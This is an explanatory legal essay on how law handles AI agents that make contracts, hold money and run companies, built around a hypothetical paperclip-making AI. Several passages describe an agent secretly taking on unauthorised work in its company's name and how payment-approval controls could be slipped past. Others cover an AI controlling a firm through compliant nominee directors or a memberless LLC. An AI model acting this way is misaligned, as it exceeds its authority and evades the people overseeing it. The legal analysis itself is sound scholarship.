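Attribution means treating what software did as the act of a person or company. The main American rules are in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that somebody uses to start an action or respond to messages without human review. The definition covers a simple order form as well as an AI that negotiates. An electronic agent is not an agent in the traditional legal sense of a person who acts for someone else.

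Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent and a human can form one too. The official comments give the example of a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer, which confirms the order and arranges the shipment.

Section 9 attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the comments, includes the acts of the person's electronic agent. The comments describe the software as a tool and find the intention that a contract needs in how the machine is programmed and used. UETA also defines a transaction as an action between two or more persons, meaning humans, companies and other legal entities, so it does not help an AI that trades on its own account.

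UETA treats human and machine errors differently. Suppose a customer types 1,000 boxes instead of 100, and the seller's software gives her no chance to correct it. She can cancel the order if she reports the error promptly, follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods and has not benefited from them. A company whose own software orders 1,000 boxes by mistake has no such right and must rely on the general law of mistake.

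The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce. A court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. E-SIGN leaves attribution to other law. According to slides by the law firm Goodwin Procter, a state can replace E-SIGN's main provisions by adopting the official text of UETA, so the federal rule matters most in New York.

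There is also an international model for such rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted it in July 2024. Unlike UETA, it expressly covers systems whose output is unpredictable. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide, which describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, such as a trading platform's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the Model Law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to take it. The guide suggests identifying that person by considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action.

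Under the Model Law, a user cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. Under an optional article, however, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. For example, if an agent that normally charges $5 for a thousand clips offers a million for $5, a buyer who noticed the error could not hold the user to that price.

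### Thirteen very expensive trades

The best-known case on contracts between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others have someone to trade with. Its program set prices by checking other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program to match. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether, a digital currency, for bitcoin. Over the next six days, the existing orders dwindled.

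The trading firm B2C2 used its own program to trade on the exchange. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of it. The program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. If there were too few orders, it used a preset price of 10 bitcoins per ether, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04.

On 19 April, because of the shortage of orders, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoins, compared with about 12 at the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because the exchange's terms described completed orders as irreversible.

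Quoine argued that the sales were invalid because the two customers had been mistaken about the price. A court can set aside a contract for one side's mistake only if the other side knew about it or, in some circumstances, should have known. No human on either side knew about these trades until afterwards, so the court examined what Boonen knew when he wrote the program, and anything he or B2C2 learned between then and the trades. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept his preset price, and whether he was trying to exploit that.

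The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that Boonen thought it unlikely anyone would trade at that price. The appeal court accepted these findings. It also thought that the customers' mistake was about how reliably the exchange would work, and this reliability was not a term of their contracts with B2C2. The contracts were valid, and Quoine had broken its own agreement with B2C2 by reversing the trades. B2C2 lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoins in trust for it.

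Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that the judges split four to one. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed the trades to be undone because any reasonable trader who learned of them would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test is hard to apply to today's AI agents. Both trading programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and Boonen could know what his program would do with an empty order book. The developer of a modern AI agent usually can't predict what price it will quote for paperclips. However, the court also considered the knowledge of whoever was running the program. If an office supplies company learned that its agent was profiting from customers' typing errors and left it running, that knowledge would probably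 count against the company.

### Rulings in 2026

Courts have decided very little about contracts made by newer AI agents. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for such agents. It was ruling on Amazon's claim under anti-hacking laws against Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon through its users' accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, according to the court, the user was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers when the assistant accessed them on the user's behalf. The digital rights group EFF quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

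This fits UETA's approach, but it doesn't settle who is bound by an assistant's purchases. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns that the ruling depended on how this assistant worked and left contract claims open. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case later that month, according to FindLaw.

In January 2026, a Chinese court ruled that a developer was not bound by its chatbot's promise to pay a user. The user, named Liang, had asked about a university, and the chatbot invented a campus. When he challenged it, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its information was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan and lost, and the ruling is final. City News Service's *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000. Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*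 reports that the court considered an AI to lack the legal capacity to express an intention. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* notes that the court also refused to treat the promise as the developer's own.

An American court would probably have reached the same result, since few people would think a developer had given a general-purpose chatbot the power to hand out its money. A shop would find it much harder to disown a price quoted by the software it uses to take orders.

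### Authority, and where it strains

The law has long dealt with human agents who make deals their principals did not want. A human agent binds the principal only when acting with actual or apparent authority.

Actual authority comes from what the principal has told the agent, including anything the instructions imply. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) gives the example of a bar manager whose job is to choose the menu, so she can order ingredients without asking each time. Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has permission. In the paper's example, the same manager tells a supplier that she may place orders. Her word alone would not normally be enough, because the belief has to come from something the bar did, such as giving her the job title or paying for her earlier orders.

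*The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this distinction to a shop whose chatbot gave a customer an invalid discount code. The chatbot's actual authority depends on its scripts and settings, while its apparent authority depends on what the shop led customers to believe. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, so no court had to decide.

Actual authority is hard to judge when a company gives an AI agent a broad goal, as an article on the legal site Mondaq points out. Suppose an office supplies company tells its agent to increase paperclip sales, and the agent starts offering 90 days' credit to firms that rarely pay their bills. Nobody at the company permitted this or thought to forbid it. A court would ask whether a human employee reasonably believed the company wanted this, but courts have no settled way to apply that test to software. Apparent authority is easier to apply because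 it depends on what customers saw. If the company's website offered them credit, they could reasonably believe the offer was real.

The rules of authority can also conflict with the idea that software is a tool. Suppose the agent takes on freelance programming in the company's name without anyone at the company noticing. Under UETA, a contract can be formed even if no human knew about it. If the agent is simply the company's tool, the company has promised to do the work. Under the rules of authority it probably hasn't, because it never told the agent to sell programming or gave customers reason to think it had. The Model Law doesn't clearly resolve this either, since it is debatable whether the company was using the agent "for that purpose".

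The Mondaq article expects courts to treat a deal as the user's own if the user had delegated some authority to the AI. There is a good case for this, because the company chose to use the agent and could have limited what it did, while customers could not. But a customer who orders software from a paperclip seller should perhaps doubt whether the agent was authorised to sell it. If the company discovers the fees and keeps them, it will probably have ratified the contract, which means accepting it after the event, even if the agent lacked authority to make it.

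### A million paperclips, delivered but not paid for

Suppose that a discount chain orders a million paperclips from an AI agent for $5,000, payable in 30 days. The clips, worth about $3,600, arrive and the chain keeps them, but it never pays. Under American law, the likely outcomes are as follows:

| Position of the seller's agent | Who can recover from the chain | How much | Whom the chain can sue if the clips are faulty |
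|---|---|---|---|
| Had a principal and acted within its authority | The principal | $5,000 | The principal |
| Exceeded its authority, but the chain reasonably trusted it | The principal | $5,000 | The principal |
| Exceeded its authority, and the chain should have known | The principal | $5,000 if it ratifies the sale, otherwise the clips or their value | The principal, if it ratifies |
| Had no principal | The owner of the clips, if there is one | The clips or their value | Probably nobody |

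If the agent works for an office supplies company and follows its instructions, the company can sue for the full price. The chain can't object that no human at the company read the order. In most states, a sale of goods for $500 or more needs a signed written record, but electronic messages can meet this requirement. A buyer that has accepted the goods has to pay for them even without a record. If the chain also used an AI agent to place the order, it still owes the money.

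**Beyond its authority.** Suppose the company had told its agent never to sell on credit. If the chain had no way of knowing this, the company is bound by the sale and can claim its $5,000 when the 30 days are up. If the company's website warned that only a manager could approve credit, the chain should have known that the agent could not, and the company can choose whether to ratify the sale. If it ratifies, it can claim $5,000, which is $1,400 more than the clips are worth. If paperclip prices had since doubled, it would do better to deny that there was a contract and ask for the clips back.

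The chain would be worse off than if it had dealt with a human. An employee who claims authority he does not have can be liable to the buyer for the resulting loss, but an AI has nothing to pay with. The company can't recover its own losses from the AI either, though it might have a claim against the firm that supplied it, depending on their contract.

If the AI appears to have no principal, a court would first try hard to attribute the sale to a person. Somebody who had put the AI online and was still collecting its earnings would be an obvious candidate, and could then sue for the $5,000. If there is nobody, there is no contract, because the chain was the only legal person involved. The AI can't sue for the price, and the chain has no seller to sue if the clips are brittle.

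Property law may still help the owner of the clips, who is probably whoever owned the wire. Even if the chain had honestly believed that the AI could sell the clips, the owner could demand them back, or claim their value if the chain had already resold them. The owner would get about $3,600, because the higher price existed only in the AI's agreement with the chain.

Another possibility is a claim in unjust enrichment, which lets a person recover a benefit that someone else has unfairly gained at that person's expense. The court in *Quoine* rejected such a claim because B2C2 had received its bitcoins under valid contracts. The chain has received a million free paperclips and has no valid contract to rely on. However, the AI can't bring this claim, just as it can't sue for the price. The owner of the wire could, but might recover only the cost of the steel, about $1,100 at the wire price assumed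 earlier. A wire supplier the AI had already paid in full would have lost nothing, so its claim would be weak.

If nobody owned the clips, which would be unusual, the chain could keep them. A buyer that knew all this would have little reason to pay unless it wanted another delivery.

The AI could protect itself by asking for payment in advance, but then the chain would have nobody to sue if the clips never came. Escrow would reduce the risk for both sides. Even then, the AI would need somewhere to receive its $5,000.

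## Holding money: bank accounts, brokerage accounts and digital wallets

If the discount chain pays its $5,000, the money can be a legal claim on an institution, which only a legal person can hold, or a digital token controlled with a secret key that any software can hold.

A bank balance is a debt. The House of Lords settled in 1848 that money paid into an English bank belongs to the bank, which owes the customer the same amount. American law works the same way. A share is a claim on a company, and most American investors hold their shares through a broker, so they have a claim on the broker too. These claims are fairly safe, because a court can order a bank to pay and federal insurance covers up to $250,000 if the bank fails. But the institution needs to know whom it owes, and it can refuse instructions.

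A token is an entry on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. To move a token, somebody sends those computers an instruction signed with the right key, and they check the signature but not the sender's name. Some tokens, such as bitcoin, have no issuer, but a stablecoin's issuer is a company that normally promises to redeem each token for a fixed amount, usually one US dollar. A self-custody wallet is software that holds the keys without involving a bank or exchange.

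| | What the holder has | Who has to prove their identity | Who can freeze it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | A debt owed by the bank | The customer, and the humans behind a company | The bank |
| Shares at a broker | A claim on the broker and the company | The same | The broker |
| Stablecoin in a self-custody wallet | A key to a token that its issuer has promised to redeem | Nobody, until someone redeems it | The issuer |
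| Bitcoin in a self-custody wallet | A key to a token | Nobody, until someone sells it for bank money | Nobody, though a court can order a person to hand over the key |

### Why software cannot be a bank's customer

American banks have had to follow detailed "know your customer" (KYC) rules since 2003. The rules are meant to make money laundering and terrorist financing harder by tying every account to a known person. Before opening an account, a bank must collect the customer's name, address and identification number (a taxpayer number for Americans), plus a date of birth if the customer is human. It must then check enough of this information to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It might look at a passport or a company's registration papers, or compare the answers with a credit bureau's records.

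Because registration papers show little about who is behind a company, banks have since 2018 also had to identify its beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control it. The rule covers anyone who owns 25% or more, directly or through other companies, and one person with significant responsibility for running the business, such as the chief executive. A company with no 25% owner still has to name someone who runs it. Listed companies and some others are exempt.

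Software fails these checks because the rules define a customer as a "person" who opens an account. The definition of a person covers humans, companies and other "entities cognizable as legal personalities", and an AI is none of these.

The rules allow accounts that serve someone or something without full legal capacity. When a parent opens an account for a child, or a member opens one for a neighborhood club that is not a legal person, the bank treats the human who opened it as the customer. A bank could handle an account for an AI in the same way. Unlike a child or a club's members, however, an AI cannot own anything, including the money in the account.

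Identity checks establish who is responsible for an account, but not who makes the decisions. Although banks also monitor open accounts for unusual payments, a payment for steel wire looks the same whether the owner or her software chose the wire. In trials, identity checks have stopped AI agents that tried to sign up for services by themselves. But they are much less of an obstacle to an agent acting for someone who is already a customer.

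### Software that trades shares

Programs place most of the orders on American stock exchanges, though they have no legal standing. Each one trades for a firm that owns the account and keeps the profits. A broker registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, connects the firm to the exchange.

Under the SEC's 2010 market access rule, a broker with access to an exchange must have automatic controls that block orders before they reach the exchange if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Since 2017, FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, has required the people mainly responsible for designing a trading algorithm to register as securities traders, which involves passing an exam, but the algorithm itself doesn't need a license.

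Knight Capital was the first broker punished under the market access rule. On August 1, 2012, Knight began using new trading code but had failed to install it on one of its eight servers. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, its system sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million the following year. The case raised no question about the software's intent, because Knight had sent the orders and its controls had failed to stop them.

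This is good evidence that software can do business on a very large scale without legal personhood, as long as a firm takes responsibility for it. But the earnings belong to the firm, as they do with the office supplies company's agent.

In May 2026 the broker Robinhood offered individual customers something similar. Customers can connect an AI agent to a separate brokerage account, and the agent can trade with the money they put there. Robinhood (2026) says it does not supervise or audit these agents, and that customers assume all the risk of the orders the agents place. Its help page, *Trading with your agent*, adds that all investment decisions are the customer's, even though customers can allow an agent to trade without asking.

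Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, according to The Information. Robinhood had 27.7 million customers, so at most about one in 400 had an account for an agent. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) notes that the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, are still developing their approach to AI.

### Meow's accounts for agents

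Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote in March 2026 that AI agents cannot open bank accounts because they cannot meet know-your-customer (KYC) requirements. According to FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts*, he argued that agents would pay with cryptocurrency instead. A month later Meow, an American financial technology company, launched a service in which agents open bank accounts for somebody else, so it conflicts with Armstrong's claim less than it may seem to.

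A user starts by asking an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to set up an account. The agent reads Meow's instructions and works through the application. According to Crawford's *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (2026), published on Meow's website, once the account is open the agent can issue payment cards, send invoices, check the balance and prepare transfers. Archetype, a venture capital firm that has invested in Meow, tried the service. Its *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that the agent worked alone until a human had to sign off the verification documents, and that the agent is not the legal account holder.

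Meow's *Terms of Service* (2026) allow only companies and other legal entities as customers, not individuals or sole proprietors. Anyone acting for the customer must be at least 18, and Meow can ask for whatever it needs to verify a control person and everyone who owns 25% or more, much as the federal rules require. Even if a company existed mainly to serve an AI, like the one formed for an agent called Manfred, Meow would still ask about the humans behind it. The customer accepts responsibility for everything that happens in the account. Although the service is designed for software, the terms tell customers to give access only to "individuals" they have authorized.

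Partner banks hold the money in Meow accounts, because Meow is not itself a bank. One partner is Cross River Bank. Its *Business Deposit Account Agreement* describes the account as a contract between the depositor and the bank, with Meow as a service provider. If the office supplies company received its $5,000 in an account at Cross River, the bank would owe the company $5,000, and neither Meow nor the agent would own any of it.

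By default, Meow's agents can request payments, but a human must approve each one. The customer can relax this rule by enabling particular kinds of transfer and setting a limit per payment or per day. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* compares the arrangement to a finance department in which one employee prepares a payment and another approves it. The limits apply to the account itself, so they don't depend on the agent obeying them.

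Under these controls, the agent that secretly takes on freelance programming to buy extra wire could still send invoices in the company's name and have the fees paid into the account, since only outgoing payments need approval. Buying the wire would be harder, because a human would see each order. But a busy manager might approve a $200 payment to the usual supplier without asking what it was for, and a company that had raised the limits to save time might not see the payment until the end of the month.

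### Banks turn away outside agents

Unlike Meow, the largest American banks are restricting AI agents' access to accounts. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an assistant that can fill in forms and buy things for its user. Some people gave agents like this their bank passwords. On October 13, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not let outside agents operate inside customers' accounts. Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab announced similar restrictions on October 16. According to National Law Review, Schwab was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorized agents to move clients' money. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* relays a report that some agents had contacted bank call centers.

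An agent that logs in with a customer's password undermines the bank's identity checks. The bank verified the customer's identity when she opened the account and has since recognized her by her password and phone. It cannot tell her apart from software using the same details, so the software can do anything she can, and the bank has no separate record of what it did. JPMorgan and Citigroup do let customers share their balances with outside tools through approved connections, which can read data but not move money.

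The banks have another reason to keep agents out, since agents could move customers' money to accounts that pay more interest. American checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, so $10,000 earns $10 a year, compared with $330 to $500 in an account paying 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings, according to an estimate reported in The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*.

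It is hard to tell how much each reason matters. Schwab is developing connections that would let it identify agents and limit what they do. These would largely solve the password problem, but Schwab doesn't plan to let agents move money through them either. That restriction is consistent with wanting to keep deposits, but also with Bank of America's explanation. Bank of America says it is limiting agents until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they authorize, and that a human should approve money leaving an account.

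A federal rule could eventually decide the matter. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share customers' data with third parties the customers had authorized. A court stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule, and the bureau is rewriting it. According to National Law Review, the open questions include who counts as a customer's authorized representative and whether banks may charge for access.

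More banks changed their terms in November. By early December, including changes that banks had announced but not yet brought into force, five large banks had the following policies:

| | Can a customer's outside agent move money? | Who bears the agent's mistakes, under the bank's terms |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No | The customer |
| Citigroup | No | The customer, even if someone hacks the agent |
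| Bank of America | Restricted | The customer, if she shared her login details |
| Wells Fargo | Yes, but the bank may block particular tools | The customer |
| PNC | Only if the bank agrees | The customer |

PNC's ban takes effect on December 19, 2026, according to Webnews' *Le banche ora lanciano l'allarme per l'utilizzo dell'AI sui conti correnti*. The policies apply to outside agents, and several of the banks are building their own. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citigroup's customers take on no extra liability when they use the bank's AI tools.

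### When the agent sends too much

Wells Fargo's terms are the clearest example of how a bank can avoid the question of whether an agent had authority. Its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that the bank may treat an AI tool's requests as if they came from the customer. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on the new terms, adds that the bank accepts no duty to check an agent's authority and holds the customer responsible even when the agent exceeds it. A customer who withdraws an agent's permission must keep proof and show it to the bank on request, and she remains liable until the bank has been told. A consultant quoted in the Realtid report wondered what would happen if a customer could prove that she had told the agent to stop but it carried on.

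The bank already applied a similar rule to humans. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for transactions by anyone they had appointed to use their account, including transactions the customers "did not want or intend". The November terms extend this rule to software, which, unlike a human delegate, has no identity of its own and cannot be sued by the customer.

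Federal law may limit these terms for consumers. Suppose a customer tells her agent to pay a $360 bill and it sends $3,600. If the transfer was authorized, she loses the extra $3,240 unless the recipient returns it. If it was unauthorized and she reports it promptly, the bank must bear most of the loss. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* puts the usual caps on a consumer's share at $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards.

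Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, defines an unauthorized transfer as one that "a person other than the consumer" started without actual authority. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, says it is unresolved what happens when an AI agent violates its user's instructions. The rule already makes a consumer responsible if she gives her card or password to someone who takes more than she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop that person's transfers. If an agent counted as such a person, Wells Fargo's terms would add little, but software is not a person. A court could treat the agent as the customer's own tool, which would make the transfer hers, or it could decide that she had authorized only $360. The answer matters because a bank's contract cannot take away rights that federal law gives consumers.

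A company selling paperclips would probably have less protection than a consumer, because Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts. If the company's agent paid a supplier of wire ten times too much, the company would mostly depend on its contract with the bank and on the supplier's willingness to return the money.

### Signed limits on what an agent can spend

Payment companies are developing a way for users to let an agent buy something without giving it a password. The user signs a mandate, a digital document that states what the agent may do. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules developed under Google's lead, uses one mandate to record the user's instructions and another to record approval of a particular purchase.

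The owner of the office supplies company might instruct the agent to buy up to 500 kilograms of steel wire for no more than $800 by Friday. Her phone would sign the instruction with a secret key, so anyone could later check that she had signed it and that nobody had changed the wording. If the agent found a seller offering the wire for $750, she could approve that order, and the seller would have a record of both her instruction and her approval. If the agent tried to order $8,000 of wire, or a paperclip machine, the order would not match her instruction and the payment company would have grounds to refuse it.

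This proof matters to sellers because the card company can take back the money for a disputed purchase unless the seller shows that the cardholder authorized it. According to Mondaq's article, without an accepted form of proof, sellers will probably keep using fraud filters that block agents altogether. Mastercard, Visa and Stripe are working on their own schemes.

Klungness and colleagues note that no court or regulator has yet tested mandates as evidence of authorization. A mandate also covers only what its author thought to write down. An agent could spend $750 on wire too brittle to bend while following its instructions, and a court would still have to decide who bears the loss.

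A mandate to buy wire would let a paperclip maximizer buy only wire, whereas the company's password would let it pay for anything until somebody noticed. An AI with no principal cannot use these schemes, because each one needs a person to sign the mandate and an account to charge.

### A wallet needs no name

A digital wallet avoids the bank's checks because creating one involves nobody else. For bitcoin and most similar currencies, a secret key is a number that somebody could produce by flipping a coin 256 times. Software uses it to calculate a public key, and from that an address to which others can send tokens. Nobody knows a practical way to reverse the calculation, and there are too many possible keys, about 10^77, to find the right one by guessing. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, point out that an address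 requires only a pair of keys. The network has no field for a name or date of birth, so it cannot distinguish a key made by a program from one made by a human.

Coinbase has built x402, a payment system for agents, on top of this. It is named after the code "402 Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s for a payment system that never arrived. When an agent asks a website for something that costs money, the site replies with this code, a price and an address to pay. The agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin, and sends its request again with the payment attached. The site, or a service working for it, checks the signature and records the payment on a blockchain. The site then sends the agent what it asked for. The agent doesn't need an account with the site, and the exchange can take a few seconds.

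The system is meant mainly for small payments. Card companies commonly charge online sellers about 30 cents plus a percentage of each sale, so a shop would lose money selling a one-cent item by card. With x402, a website could charge an agent one cent to look up the price of steel. A paperclip-making AI could also sell this way. If it charged 10 cents to check an engineering drawing, it would need 50,000 sales to afford the $5,000 machine that ACCO found on Alibaba.

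In February 2026, Coinbase added Agentic Wallets, which let developers create and fund a wallet for an agent within minutes. Coinbase keeps the private keys on its secured systems, and the agent requests payments within limits its user has set. An agent that generated its own key would have no such limits, but it would have to keep the key safe, because anyone who copied it could take all the money.

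The amounts are still small. FinTech Weekly reported that x402 had processed more than 50 million transactions by March 9, 2026. Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* cites the cryptocurrency site DailyCoin for a total of more than $600 million in payments and nearly 500,000 active wallets by early 2026. Visa's cards carry $600 million in less than half an hour. The figures are also weak evidence of what agents earn. A wallet costs almost nothing to make, so one developer can have thousands, and payments between the developer's own wallets count toward the total.

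### Spending the tokens

Marino and Juels argue that authorities cannot freeze accounts on a blockchain or halt its payments. This is broadly right for bitcoin, but not for the main stablecoins, whose issuers can block an address. In August 2022, Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze about $75,000 of it after the US government imposed sanctions on a service for disguising cryptocurrency payments. The owners of the blocked addresses still had their keys, but USDC's program rejected any transfer they signed.

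The US GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes effect by January 2027 at the latest, will require stablecoin issuers to be able to block and freeze tokens and to obey lawful orders to do so. Since x402 payments are mostly in stablecoins, an issuer could shut out a misbehaving agent much as a bank could. But it would first have to learn which addresses the agent was using, and issuers generally act on sanctions or requests from the authorities. Issuers would have little reason to investigate an AI that quietly checked engineering drawings for 10 cents each.

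With bitcoin, the AI wouldn't have to rely on an issuer, but its savings would rise and fall with the price. A paperclip maker waits about 90 days between buying wire and getting paid for the clips. Savings held in bitcoin could lose a quarter of their value in that time, much more than the profit margin on a box of clips.

With either kind of token, the AI would have trouble buying wire. Other software companies may accept stablecoins for data or computing time, but a steel supplier, a landlord or an electricity company will usually want dollars in a bank account. Exchanges that turn tokens into bank money have to identify their customers, and so do issuers when they redeem stablecoins directly. Marino and Juels describe these conversion points as where governments can exert control, which is why regulators have concentrated on them. Clippy had a similar difficulty in 2011.

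A human could accept the AI's tokens and pay the supplier in dollars. But a firm that regularly moved money for others might need a license in every state where it operated. Klungness and colleagues explain that this depends on whether the firm receives the money or has meaningful control over it. A company that only writes wallet software probably doesn't need a license, but a company that can hold back or redirect payments may. A licensed firm would then have to run its own identity checks.

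If the AI has no principal, its tokens may have no legal owner. As with stolen paperclips, the AI could not sue a thief who copied its key and emptied the wallet. Unlike a card payment, a token payment can't be reversed, so a buyer who typed $5,000 instead of $50 would have to ask the AI for a refund, and would have nobody to sue if it refused. If somebody switched off the server and deleted the only copy of the key, the tokens would stay on the ledger, but nobody could spend them.

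The discount chain could send $5,000 in stablecoins to the AI's address in a few seconds, but its accounts department would probably first ask for an invoice with a company's name on it.

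## Companies as intermediaries

The discount chain's accounts department wants an invoice with a company's name on it, but a company would give the AI much more than a name. Technical.ly notes that companies have so far served human purposes, such as letting people pool their money and limit each person's losses.

Suppose an AI runs the business of a company called Clipworks LLC. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible type of American company whose owners, called members, set most of its internal rules in a contract called an operating agreement. Clipworks owns the wire, the machines and the clips, and it can sue a customer over an unpaid bill. The AI's legal position stays the same. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki classes algorithms as property, so Clipworks could also own the software that runs it.

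Clipworks also outlasts the people and programs that work for it. If its founder dies, or a newer model replaces the AI, the company still owns the clips and owes its suppliers. Limited liability matters less to the AI, which has no other property to protect, than to humans, who are more willing to fund a clip-making machine because of it.

LoPucki argues that a program without a company could collect ransoms in bitcoin but could not rent a building, open a bank account or sue anyone. It could pretend to be human, but that would require fraud, and someone could discover the pretense at any time. With a company it wouldn't need to pretend, because customers are used to dealing with whichever employee or lawyer a company sends, and few ever meet the owner.

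### Owning a company and running it

The owner of a one-person paperclip firm also signs for it and decides what it makes. Larger firms split these roles. Owners have a right to the profits and can usually choose the managers. Managers have formal authority, the legal power to bind the company. Whoever makes the decisions has practical control, even without a title. An AI cannot own a company, and LLC statutes generally expect members and managers to be persons, but an AI could have practical control if the company always followed its advice.

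| The AI's position | Who owns the company | Who has formal authority | Who makes the decisions | Who can stop the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool of a human-owned firm | Humans | Humans | Humans | Any manager |
| De facto manager | Humans | Humans | Mostly the AI | The owners, if they pay attention |
| Sole decision-maker | Nobody, or another company | Nobody apart from the operating agreement | The AI | Courts, regulators and creditors |

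The business formation company doola (2026) sells a service in which the AI is a tool for doing the paperwork and the founder owns the company. The founder tells an assistant such as Claude about the company she wants, the assistant passes the details to doola, and she receives a link to pay.

Luna, an AI that runs a shop in San Francisco, is closer to a de facto manager. It chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the employees, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. But the shop is an experiment, and the people who set it up can end it.

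LoPucki concludes that an AI could control a company through a compliant human board. Some offshore firms supply "nominee directors", who sit on a company's board and follow a client's instructions. LoPucki cites a report of two people who were each listed as directors of more than 4,000 companies. Someone working 2,000 hours a year could spend, on average, less than half an hour a year on each. The law requires directors to do what they believe is best for the company, but a client can dismiss a nominee who disobeys.

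British law defines a "shadow director" as a person whose instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow. An AI is not a person, so on a plain reading it cannot be a shadow director, even if the directors follow its instructions. A court would have to look for a human who was instructing the AI, or hold the directors responsible for obeying it.

A de facto manager's position is also insecure. If Clipworks has one human member, by default she can rewrite the operating agreement whenever she likes. She could dismiss the AI and spend the paperclip income on herself.

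### A company with no members

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law already allows an LLC in which no human has this power. He defends the idea against its critics in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019).

The argument relies on an ordinary feature of contracts. The parties can agree that something outside the contract will determine what they owe. If a lease ties the rent to an official price index, the tenant owes more when the index rises, even though the statisticians have no authority over her. An operating agreement is also a contract, and it can require the company to follow the output of a certain program. The agreement is what gives that output legal effect, so the program doesn't have to be a person, or even intelligent, as long as a court can verify what the output was.

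Bayern's construction has four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC with herself as the only member. Nobody disputes that she can.
2. The company adopts an operating agreement under which it acts as the software decides. One possible objection is that such an open-ended agreement is too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer ones, and that the drafter can make it as definite as necessary.
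3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the company, which can own both.
4. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members left. Most of the controversy is about this step.

The company is the legal person, and the software determines what it does. Because the software itself does not become a person, Idaho's and Utah's bans on AI personhood don't clearly apply.

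The company would still have to obey the law. A customer could sue it, and the state could dissolve it. If nobody answered a lawsuit, the court could rule for the other side by default, so the software would need to be able to hire a lawyer. Bayern suggests the founder could put one on retainer before leaving.

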